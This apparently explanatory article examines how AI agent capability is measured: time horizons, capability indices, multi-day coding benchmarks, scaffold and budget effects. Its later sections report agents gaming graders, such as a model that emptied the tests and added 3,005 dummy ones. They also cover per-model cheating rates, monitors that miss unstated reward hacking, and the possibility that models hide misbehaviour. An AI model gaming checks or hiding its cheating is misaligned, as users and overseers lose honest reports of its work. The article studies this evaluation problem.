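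The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has also grown since the original paper, where the 50% horizon was four to six times as long. Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, a model with a 50% horizon of one working week would have an 80% horizon of about four hours.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If scoring mistakes made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

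METR's time horizons may also be too low because they don't account for how often people fail at the same tasks. Instead of using a fixed success rate, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks failed, and if many people failed because they lacked the right expertise or gave up, the comparison makes models look better than they are.

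### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best check on METR's trend is a measure that does not use human times at all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method also comes from item response theory, but it treats whole benchmarks as the questions:

**expected score = σ(a × (C − D))**

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A fitting program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the published scores.

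Epoch AI can place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. Suppose that an old model was tested only on benchmark X, a new model only on the harder benchmark Y, and a third model on both. The third model's two scores show how much harder Y is than X, which makes the old and new models comparable. When one benchmark saturates, others can replace it. The drawback is that the units have no meaning on their own, so a score of 150 does not correspond to any particular job.

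Scores on this index have risen steadily for years, which supports the direction of METR's trend, and they track METR's results closely. Naam reports that, among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model 15 points ahead should have a horizon eight times as long. Forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons for models that METR has not tested. These estimates can't independently confirm how long the horizons are, because any error in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans carries over to them.

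The index avoids the objections about who METR timed and how, but not the objection about training. Companies train for coding and maths, and benchmarks in those fields count towards the index. Because the index and METR's time horizon both depend on what companies train for, they can rise together even if other abilities lag.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR also found exponential growth in time horizons in other fields. Horizons in maths were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

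*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of math-based programming problems and compared the results with those from a different formula for how success declines on longer problems. The two approaches ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. But the paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of human times, the type of problem and the attempts available for each model.

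In a reply published by Transformer, an AI news site, Witkin argues that agreement between fields proves little if every measurement has the same fault. Witkin points out that many of the other benchmarks rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans and use equally unrealistic tasks, and that companies train hard for all of them.

The time-horizon method works badly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a person needs for a video-understanding task barely predicted whether a model would succeed at it. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in these cases, because a model is almost as likely to fail a short task as a long one.

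A published time horizon is probably right to within a factor of two or three for self-contained software tasks, but it can be wrong by a factor of 100 for other work. The upward trend is much better established. Gains remain large when the horizon is calculated with different formulas or different estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks, and an index that doesn't use human completion times also shows large gains. These gains are mostly in work that a program can check.

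### Whether growth has sped up

The claim of faster growth is the easiest to overturn because it depends on comparing short tasks with long ones. At one doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown about 24-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR measured 91-fold growth in version 1.1, nearly four times as much, and 54-fold growth in the first version, a little over twice as much. If METR had overestimated the length of its long tasks by those factors relative to its short ones, growth would not have accelerated.

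Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, so the overestimates would have to be consistent. That is possible, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised the possibility that a consistent error in the guessed times led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. Kwa is less concerned about the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000 and even a large error would barely change the slope. When METR switched to version 1.1, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although the doubling time for recent models fell.

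Progress also looks less dramatic at the 80% horizon. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons rose quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to a slower rate of growth. Opus 4.6 was far above the trend at 50% but close to it at 80%. According to the same discussion, some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides better evidence of a change in 2024. According to the same post, progress on the index became roughly twice as fast early that year, at about the time horizons began to grow faster. Errors in human times cannot explain the faster progress on the index. The most likely cause is the spread of reinforcement learning, which improves the skills that both measures test. Those skills probably began improving faster in 2024, though the speedup may be smaller than METR's figures indicate.

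The evidence for a second acceleration after October 2025 is less clear. In May 2026, Marcus noted that Mythos Preview was not far off the existing trend on the index. METR later examined progress inside Anthropic, including models the company had not released. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to three times. Zvi adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

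A longer record would help separate a jump from a lasting change. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's version 1.1 data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

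## Tests that take days, with partial credit or open-ended scores

Longer tasks postpone saturation, which is one reason METR added week-long tasks in TH2, but they also make pass-or-fail scores less informative. Suppose a job has 50 stages that all have to work. An agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of finishing. An agent that makes half as many mistakes gets each stage right 95% of the time and finishes about 8% of such jobs. On a benchmark of 20 jobs, the weaker agent will probably solve none and the better one only one or two, and there is nearly a one in five chance that both will score zero.

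Long runs are also expensive, so evaluators can afford few of them. Some benchmark designers score only the finished product despite these limits. Others give credit for completed stages, or measure how much an agent can improve something that already works.

### Whole projects, scored by the outcome

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One was to port Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers, from Go to Rust, and another was to build a working copy of the chat application Slack. Agents had between two and ten hours, depending on the task. On most tasks they could run some visible tests as they worked, but stricter hidden tests decided the result. For Slack and three other products, a second agent also scored the finished copy by using it through its user interface, and the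 lower of the two scores counted.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each task. None succeeded in as many as 30% of its attempts. The best, according to ZenML, was Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 26%, or 26 of its 100 attempts. Attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average, but a few very large runs raised that figure. The median was 7.6 million and the largest was 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens, and most of the rest was earlier text from the same run, fed back to the model.

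To find out why agents fail, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed runs from ten of the tasks. It attributed 526 failures to the agents. In 42% of them the agent submitted code that did not work, in 31% it ran out of time, in 15% it tried to cheat and in 8% it stopped too early. Nearly all the failures showed signs of poor checking, so better testing might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, which is a reason for some caution about its classifications.

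In many long runs, the agent had got stuck. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 42% among runs with the least repetition to 3% among those with the most. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens passed 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest. A smaller token budget wouldn't necessarily improve results, because an agent that solves a task early also stops early.

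### Credit for each stage

In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, a program scores every stage of a task from 0 to 1. The 46 tasks include repairing a robot's mapping software and reproducing published experiments. The overall score is a weighted average:

**R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)**

Here *r* is the score for a stage and *w* is its weight. The weights are equal unless the designers gave the final goal more weight. Suppose a task has four stages and the last counts double. An agent that completes two stages, gets halfway through the third and never reaches the fourth scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5, or 0.5, instead of the zero it would get on a pass-or-fail test.

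Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task and counted a score of at least 0.95 as a pass. Only 50 of the 782 runs passed, while 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 runs, or 63%, had done part of the work. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks, or 28.3%, and completed nine of them perfectly.

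The weights have no fixed relation to how long each stage takes a person, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the work is done. The 90-minute time limit also matters, because 79% of the unsuccessful runs ended when time ran out. More time would presumably raise the scores, though few of these runs were close to finishing. Their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. In another 14 runs, an agent with a score of at least 0.75 stopped by itself before finishing. On one task, seven models did so with about 20 minutes left.

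*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks that take an expert about 17 hours each on average. Like SWE-bench, it tests both the new requirements and existing features, but it scores the two separately. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the best result, each passing 16.7% of the tasks. Agents' failure rate on 17-hour jobs in general may be lower, because the tasks were selected to be hard for them. Feng and colleagues started with 958 university assignments and 50 jobs from research and engineering, tried Codex on them, and discarded most of the assignments because it already handled them well.

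The stage scores show that many attempts failed near the start. Opus 4.6 earned less than 30% of the credit for new requirements in 38% of its attempts, and the open-weight models did so in 58% to 65%. Partial credit can also make a result look better than it is, because one broken feature can be a serious problem for users even when the other checks pass. In Opus 4.6's attempts, about 99% of the checks on existing features still passed on average, but 22% of the attempts broke at least one of those features.

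Feng and colleagues also measured how much human help changes the results. When a person gave Opus 4.6 a plan without code, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. With a plan and an average of 2.1 interventions per task, it reached 61.7%. Letting the agent see its test results and try again, with no human help, brought the rate to 55%, which on 20 tasks is less than one task short of the result with a plan alone. Much of the agent's original shortfall apparently came from lacking a reliable way to check its work.

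*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also records which stages depend on others. It represents each of its 112 tasks as a graph, with arrows from each unit of work to the units that need it. For example, a program has to be able to store messages before it can search them. The tasks come from sequences of pull requests, university projects and series of research papers that build on one another. They contain more than 5,300 units, each with its own tests. A unit counts only once everything it depends on works, and its tests stay in force afterwards, so an agent loses credit if it later breaks what it has built. Agents can read these tests but are not told which units currently count.

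Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, completing 25% of the tasks and passing 53% of the tests with the help of a program that sent it back to unfinished work whenever it stopped. Without that program, it completed 17% and passed 41%. In ordinary use, a person might have to tell the agent to continue, so the higher scores may overstate how well it works without automatic restarts.

LoopsBench gives unusually direct evidence of progress because Li, Fang and colleagues ran several generations of models on the same tasks in the same scaffold. In Codex, with automatic restarts, GPT-5 completed 8% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 13% and GPT-5.5 completed 21%. The share of tests passed rose from 37% to 44% and then 51%. The tasks come from public material, so contamination may explain some of the gain.

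Agents fail at different points on different benchmarks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original code. Failed attempts typically still pass at least 90% of the tests (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, 2026), whereas many LongCLI-Bench attempts fail near the start. The way the tasks are divided probably explains some of this difference. In LongCLI-Bench, an early mistake can block every later stage, but most commands in a rebuilt program can work even if one is faulty. Partial scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

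MirrorCode also has some of the longest runs in any benchmark. One lasted 19 days without human involvement and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks overall, and The Decoder cites an estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take an engineer two to 17 weeks. But the original programs are public, and Epoch AI can't rule out that memorization helped.

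### Whether errors accumulate

Agents may fail long tasks only because there are more chances to fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time. If the repairs are independent, it should complete all four 0.8^4, or about 41%, of the time. If it manages only 10%, the length of the job must be causing some further difficulty, or the short tests were easier than the corresponding parts of the full job. The "horizon residual" measures the gap:

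**Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)**

To get P_expected, an evaluator starts the same agent at each stage, with all the earlier work already correct, and multiplies the success rates from all the stages. P_observed is the agent's success rate when it does the whole job itself. In the example, Γ is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. A value of zero would mean the success rates on the short stages fully predict the success rate on the long task. A negative value would mean the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it notices and repairs its mistakes during a full run.

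None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed, including SWE-Marathon, makes this comparison in full, so nobody has established by this standard how much long tasks measure beyond what matched short ones would. But the ChainSWE benchmark comes close for one cause of failure, and its results show that agents' mistakes accumulate, at least over a series of bug fixes. It has 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. ChainSWE scores each bug separately, so more chances to fail cannot explain the drop. Of the 663 later failures, 318 were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code.

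SWE-Milestone suggests the same thing. Agents score about 80% or more on its milestones when each starts from a clean copy of the project, but the best score for continuous work is 38%. This evidence is looser because nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the continuous run.

Another possible cause is the growing record of the conversation. When it becomes too long, a scaffold may replace part of it with a summary. In SWE-Marathon, one scaffold did this in 71 runs, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. The summaries may have left out something important, but agents that are already failing also tend to run long enough to need a summary. An evaluator would have to run the same tasks with and without summaries to separate these explanations.

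Bad tests could also produce a false residual. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with hand-written tests on 1.4% of runs and with tests taken from pull requests on 32.4%. Errors on that scale could easily hide a modest effect of task length or create a false one.

### Scoring the size of an improvement

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, give agents 36 pieces of software or machine-learning work that are correct but perform poorly, and two to 12 hours to improve them. For tasks about speed, the score is:

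**score = ½ × log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R)**

Here *m* is the running time the agent achieves, *m_B* is the time at the start and *m_R* is the time of a human-written reference solution. Matching the reference earns 0.5. In one task, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds, which gives a score of about 0.93. AutoLab caps scores at 1, which an agent would reach here at about 13 milliseconds. On tasks with a different kind of measure, such as the quality of a trained model, matching the reference can earn the maximum. AutoLab is therefore less open-ended than it may appear, although the best average score, 0.68 for Opus 4.6, still leaves room for improvement.

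Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of changing the code and measuring the result. Grok 4.20 ran the measurement once and soon stopped. Across all tasks, models that took more steps and worked longer tended to score higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicted success better than the quality of the first attempt did. But a capable model may persist because it can still find improvements, so persistence may be partly a result of skill.

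A small experiment suggests that persistence itself also helps. On 25 of the tasks, Xu and colleagues used a different scaffold and told the agents to keep optimising instead of submitting their first working version. MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 0.13, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. The scaffold and the instructions changed together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Persistence probably helps more in AutoLab than in SWE-Marathon because AutoLab agents can measure the effect of every change. But they still have to submit before their budget runs out. About a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models scored zero, and in some of those runs, the agent had used its whole budget without submitting anything.

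### The expenditure horizon

An agent's large improvement may still be poor value if a person could have made it for less. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares agents with people at equal cost. As spending increases, an agent's progress typically rises quickly and then levels off as it runs out of ideas, while a person's rises more slowly but continues. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person is better value. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, and METR would have to compare costs in another way.

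METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what a person's progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements. These took about 142 hours and gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind all the recent records from their code and discussions, which gave 10 hours per 1%. But Opus had underestimated the six known cases, so METR raised its estimates by 58%, to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The true cost could be much higher, because one contestant had spent roughly another 500 hours during the year thinking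 about and discussing ideas.

Six models then started from a March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run had 32 graphics processors and could cost up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments on the processors accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. METR attributes this high share partly to an inefficient scaffold.

All the models seemed to make progress, but training times vary slightly from run to run. If the times have a standard deviation of 0.5%, an agent that tries 100 useless changes and keeps the fastest result will appear to have made the program about 1.25% faster. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

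Opus 4.8 had the longest, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3% at METR's price for human work. Its final speedup was about 1.5%, while a person would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and 50% of GPT-5.5's, came from changes worth accepting. One rejected change, which froze part of the model when it was very close to the target, was too closely fitted to this contest. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" but praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found.

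The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human labor changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The contrast between older models that made no real progress and newer ones that made some is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

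METR first tried an older starting point, but Opus 4.7 mentioned later improvements by name, a clear case of contamination. For the March 2026 record, METR questioned the models and found no sign that they knew of later improvements. The agents worked alone, so the results do not show how much they could help a skilled contestant.

### How quickly the scores date, and who produced them

| Test | Published | Main builders | Best result |
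|---|---|---|---|
| LongCLI-Bench | February 2026 | Chinese universities and AI labs | 16.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | June 2026 | The company Abundant, with outside contributors | 26%, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| AutoLab | June 2026 | Universities, with authors at NVIDIA, Google and Bake AI | 0.68 out of 1, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| LoopsBench | 2026 | Microsoft and universities | 25%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
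| NanoGPT study | July 2026 | METR | $3,300, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | October 2026 | Tencent and universities | 28.3%, Grok 4.5 |

Several builders included their own products in their tests, but none came first. Tencent's Hy3 passed one task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came third of six scaffolds running the same model on LoopsBench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on AutoLab.

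Companies that sell training data benefit when agents fail a test, because the failures are a reason to buy more data. Mercor (2026), one such company, published SWE-Marathon-Ext in August, with 12 tasks modelled on commercial products such as Shopify and Zendesk. GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean pass rate of 74% and GPT-5.5 had 73%. GPT-5.5 had solved less than 30% of the original SWE-Marathon, so differences between the tests must explain its higher figure.

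None of the six tests in the table included models from autumn 2026. Snorkel AI, another seller of training data, included some of them in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The exam's 122 long tasks come from many professions, so it is only indirect evidence about coding. The newer models still left many of the tasks partly done. Gemini 4 Carbon fully passed 45.9% of them and scored 77.4% with partial credit, and GPT-6 Astra fully passed 42.6% and scored 73.1%.

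## How setup, spending and cheating change a score

A benchmark score depends on the scaffold, budget and grader as well as the model. On LoopsBench, for example, automatic restarts alone raised an agent's score.

A model's score can depend heavily on the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Both results are genuine, but only the lower one is fair to compare with other models' scores in the standard setup.

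### One model in several scaffolds

Several studies kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only the scaffold. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures below come from a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Vats and Golev measured MiniMax M2.5 and quote the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and Han measured the other three models.

| Model | Tasks | Scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score |
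|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2 | 52.1% | 57.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | 3 | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 from SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The 45 longest in SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 from SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 93.1% | 95.1% |

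The gaps range from 2 to 14 points. Liu and Han also cite two studies that found wider gaps: 23.8 points across six scaffolds and 27.4 points across five, mostly from single runs.

No scaffold was best for every model. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash its highest score in the table and Qwen3.8-27B its lowest. Qwen's replies sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when that happens, which probably explains much of why Qwen scored lower there. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold hardly mattered overall, but the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. A scaffold can also interfere with the grader. Thirteen runs in that study failed because the grader crashed. The agent had rebuilt a component with a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used.

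Newer models may depend less on the scaffold for short repairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about ten points higher with a fuller set of tools than in a minimal scaffold, while Opus 5.5's scores differed by only two points. Even on the 45 longest tasks, Opus 5.5's results in the three scaffolds were within two tasks of one another. The trend is tentative because the older figures come from several sources with different settings. Models trained inside one scaffold are an exception. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A buyer who plans to use a model in other software should therefore be wary of a score from the vendor's own product.

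Two scaffolds with the same pass rate can need different amounts of supervision. Vats and Golev found that Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. OpenHands was the only one of the three that submitted plausible but wrong solutions, in six of 50 runs with one model and eight of 50 with the other. A user notices at once when an agent stops, but has to check finished work to find the error.

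### Tokens, attempts and picking the best

A larger token budget lets an agent reason for longer, test more of its work and recover from more mistakes. According to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, the UK AI Security Institute tested leading models in software, maths, medicine and cybersecurity in June 2026 and found that they solved harder tasks when they had more tokens and attempts. This is consistent with the lower pass rate of SWE-Marathon's longest runs. Under any given limit, the longest runs are often the ones in trouble, but raising the limit helps runs that would otherwise have ended too soon.

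Giving every scaffold the same token budget can be unfair. Desai and colleagues report that in SWE-Marathon, the median GPT-5.5 run used 0.4 million tokens in a simple scaffold called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. A limit of two million tokens would not affect most Terminus 2 runs but would cut off more than half of the Codex runs. Monetary cost is a better common measure, although it also depends on the scaffold. Liu and Han found that, on the same tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

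Evaluators can also spend more by letting the agent try again. If it has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance of at least one success is 76%. Researchers call the 30% figure pass@1 and the 76% figure pass@4.

The 76% chance that at least one of four solutions is correct helps only a user who can recognise a correct one. Someone with a reliable test can check all four and keep one that passes, at four times the cost of a single attempt. Someone who picks at random still has a 30% chance of getting a correct solution. A reviewer who picks a correct solution 80% of the time when there is one would succeed 61% of the time (0.76 × 0.8). A company can fairly use a second model or visible tests to choose among attempts, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the hidden tests and the company states how many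 attempts it used.

The arithmetic also assumes that the agent has the same chance of solving every task. An agent might instead always solve two of ten tasks, solve another two half the time and never solve the other six. Its average success rate per attempt is again 30%, but with four attempts it solves only about 39% of the tasks at least once. METR's results for GPT-5, which always passed some tasks and always failed others, look more like this second case.

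### Under-elicitation

An outside tester can instead get a lower score than the model is capable of, which evaluators call under-elicitation. The tester may choose an unsuitable scaffold, set too small a budget or count crashes as failures. In a study that Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% when it had only a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Of 746 failed SWE-Marathon runs that Desai and colleagues examined, 141 had crashed before the agent did anything.

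Evaluators can often find the problem in the records of failed runs. A reply that breaks off halfway or a command that never ran suggests a fault in the setup. Evaluators can also double the budget and see whether the score rises. Some choices have no obviously right answer, such as whether to tell agents how much time they have. Desai and colleagues did not tell them, and acknowledge that an agent might plan differently if it knew.

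Separate practice tasks keep METR from tuning the scaffold to the test. Companies can also help with setup. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex.

A company knows its own model well and has a strong incentive to find the setup that suits it best, so its score may be higher than an outsider's even if it exaggerates nothing. To measure a trend over time, evaluators need to put similar effort into old and new models. If an evaluator spends two weeks adjusting the scaffold for a new model and no time on its predecessor, some of the measured gain comes from those adjustments.

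### Passing without doing the task

An agent can pass without doing the task if it finds the expected answers, alters the tests, writes code that recognises the test cases, or hands the work to an existing program that the rules forbid. The security startup Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that such reward hacking often begins in training, where a model earns rewards for passing automatic checks and can learn to pass them without doing the task.

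SWE-Marathon's Kubernetes task requires at least 3,000 tests to pass. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded after about 25 steps that the real job was infeasible, then emptied the existing tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. The grader detected the change and gave it no credit. Attempts to cheat in SWE-Marathon used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

It is sometimes debatable whether an agent has cheated. A user with a real bug would be pleased if an agent found a published fix online, but copying that fix on a benchmark doesn't show that the agent can solve the problem itself. Benchmark designers therefore have to specify what is allowed, and their wording may affect how often agents cheat. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said that instructions such as "Do your own work"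 can sometimes be effective.

Evaluators usually start with automatic flags and then have people check them. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR staff looked for unusually high scores on RE-Bench and read those runs. Where they found cheating, they read every other run on the same tasks and found many more attempts that had failed and so had not raised the score. On pass-or-fail tasks, cheating and honest success both earn full marks, so METR had another model read the runs. Both methods produced many false alarms. METR now combines flags from models with keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it changes any scores.

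UK AISI's monitor reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. To estimate how much cheating the monitor misses, UK AISI tested it on cases that people had already found. The institute treats the rates of cheating it detects as lower bounds. Agents do not always write down what they are doing, which makes cheating harder to detect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that relied only on such statements would have missed the other 28%.

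### How often agents cheat

Desai and colleagues checked all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 10.2% it submitted work clearly designed to fool the grader. The rate of such submissions was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The scaffold seems to matter here too, since cheating accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2.

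None of the 132 submissions that the audit identified as cheating earned credit, but a cheat that fooled both the grader and the audit would have counted as an honest pass. Many other benchmarks are easier to exploit. Desai and colleagues cite a study that found graders vulnerable to reward hacking in more than 15% of tasks across five command-line benchmarks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on METR's own long tasks that at first received a passing score even though the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least 16% of the scored successes were invalid, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, if an agent appeared to pass 50 of 100 such runs, at most 42 of those passes would be valid.

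METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this choice mattered more than anything else. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
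|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which represents about 20 months of progress at the growth rate METR measured in version 1.1 for models since 2023. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It believed the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

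How cheating was counted had made less difference a few months earlier. Gentic.news reports that GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success. Counting it as success would still have moved GPT-5.4 from far behind Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, to slightly ahead.

Some of the newest models cheat much less in tests designed to tempt them. In December 2026 Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Even a low rate can matter in daily use. An agent with a 4.1% chance of cheating at each opportunity has a 57% chance of cheating at least once in a week with 20 opportunities.

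These rates depend on the test. Opus 5.5 was also the most honest model on CheatBench, a benchmark CAIS introduced in 2026, but its rate there was 11%. The next best model's rate was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at hiding what it does. METR raises this possibility about future models, and finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was mostly obvious.

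### How to read a company's results table

When Alibaba's Qwen team presented Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026, it reported 61.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 59.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, as Vats and Golev record. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the lead of 2.3 points amounts to about two tasks. The paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives two other scores for Opus 4.5, from different scaffolds:

| Source of Opus 4.5's score | Opus 4.5 | Lead of Qwen 3.6 Plus |
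|---|---|---|
| Qwen's comparison | 59.3% | 2.3 points |
| Benchmark paper, better scaffold | 57.8% | 3.8 points |
| Benchmark paper, worse scaffold | 52.1% | 9.5 points |

Qwen fairly used the highest of the three scores for its rival. But its own model's score would probably change in another scaffold too, so the table is weak evidence even of how the two models rank. A reader should look for the scaffold's name and check whether every model ran in it. If each model ran in its maker's own product, the table compares those products rather than the models alone.

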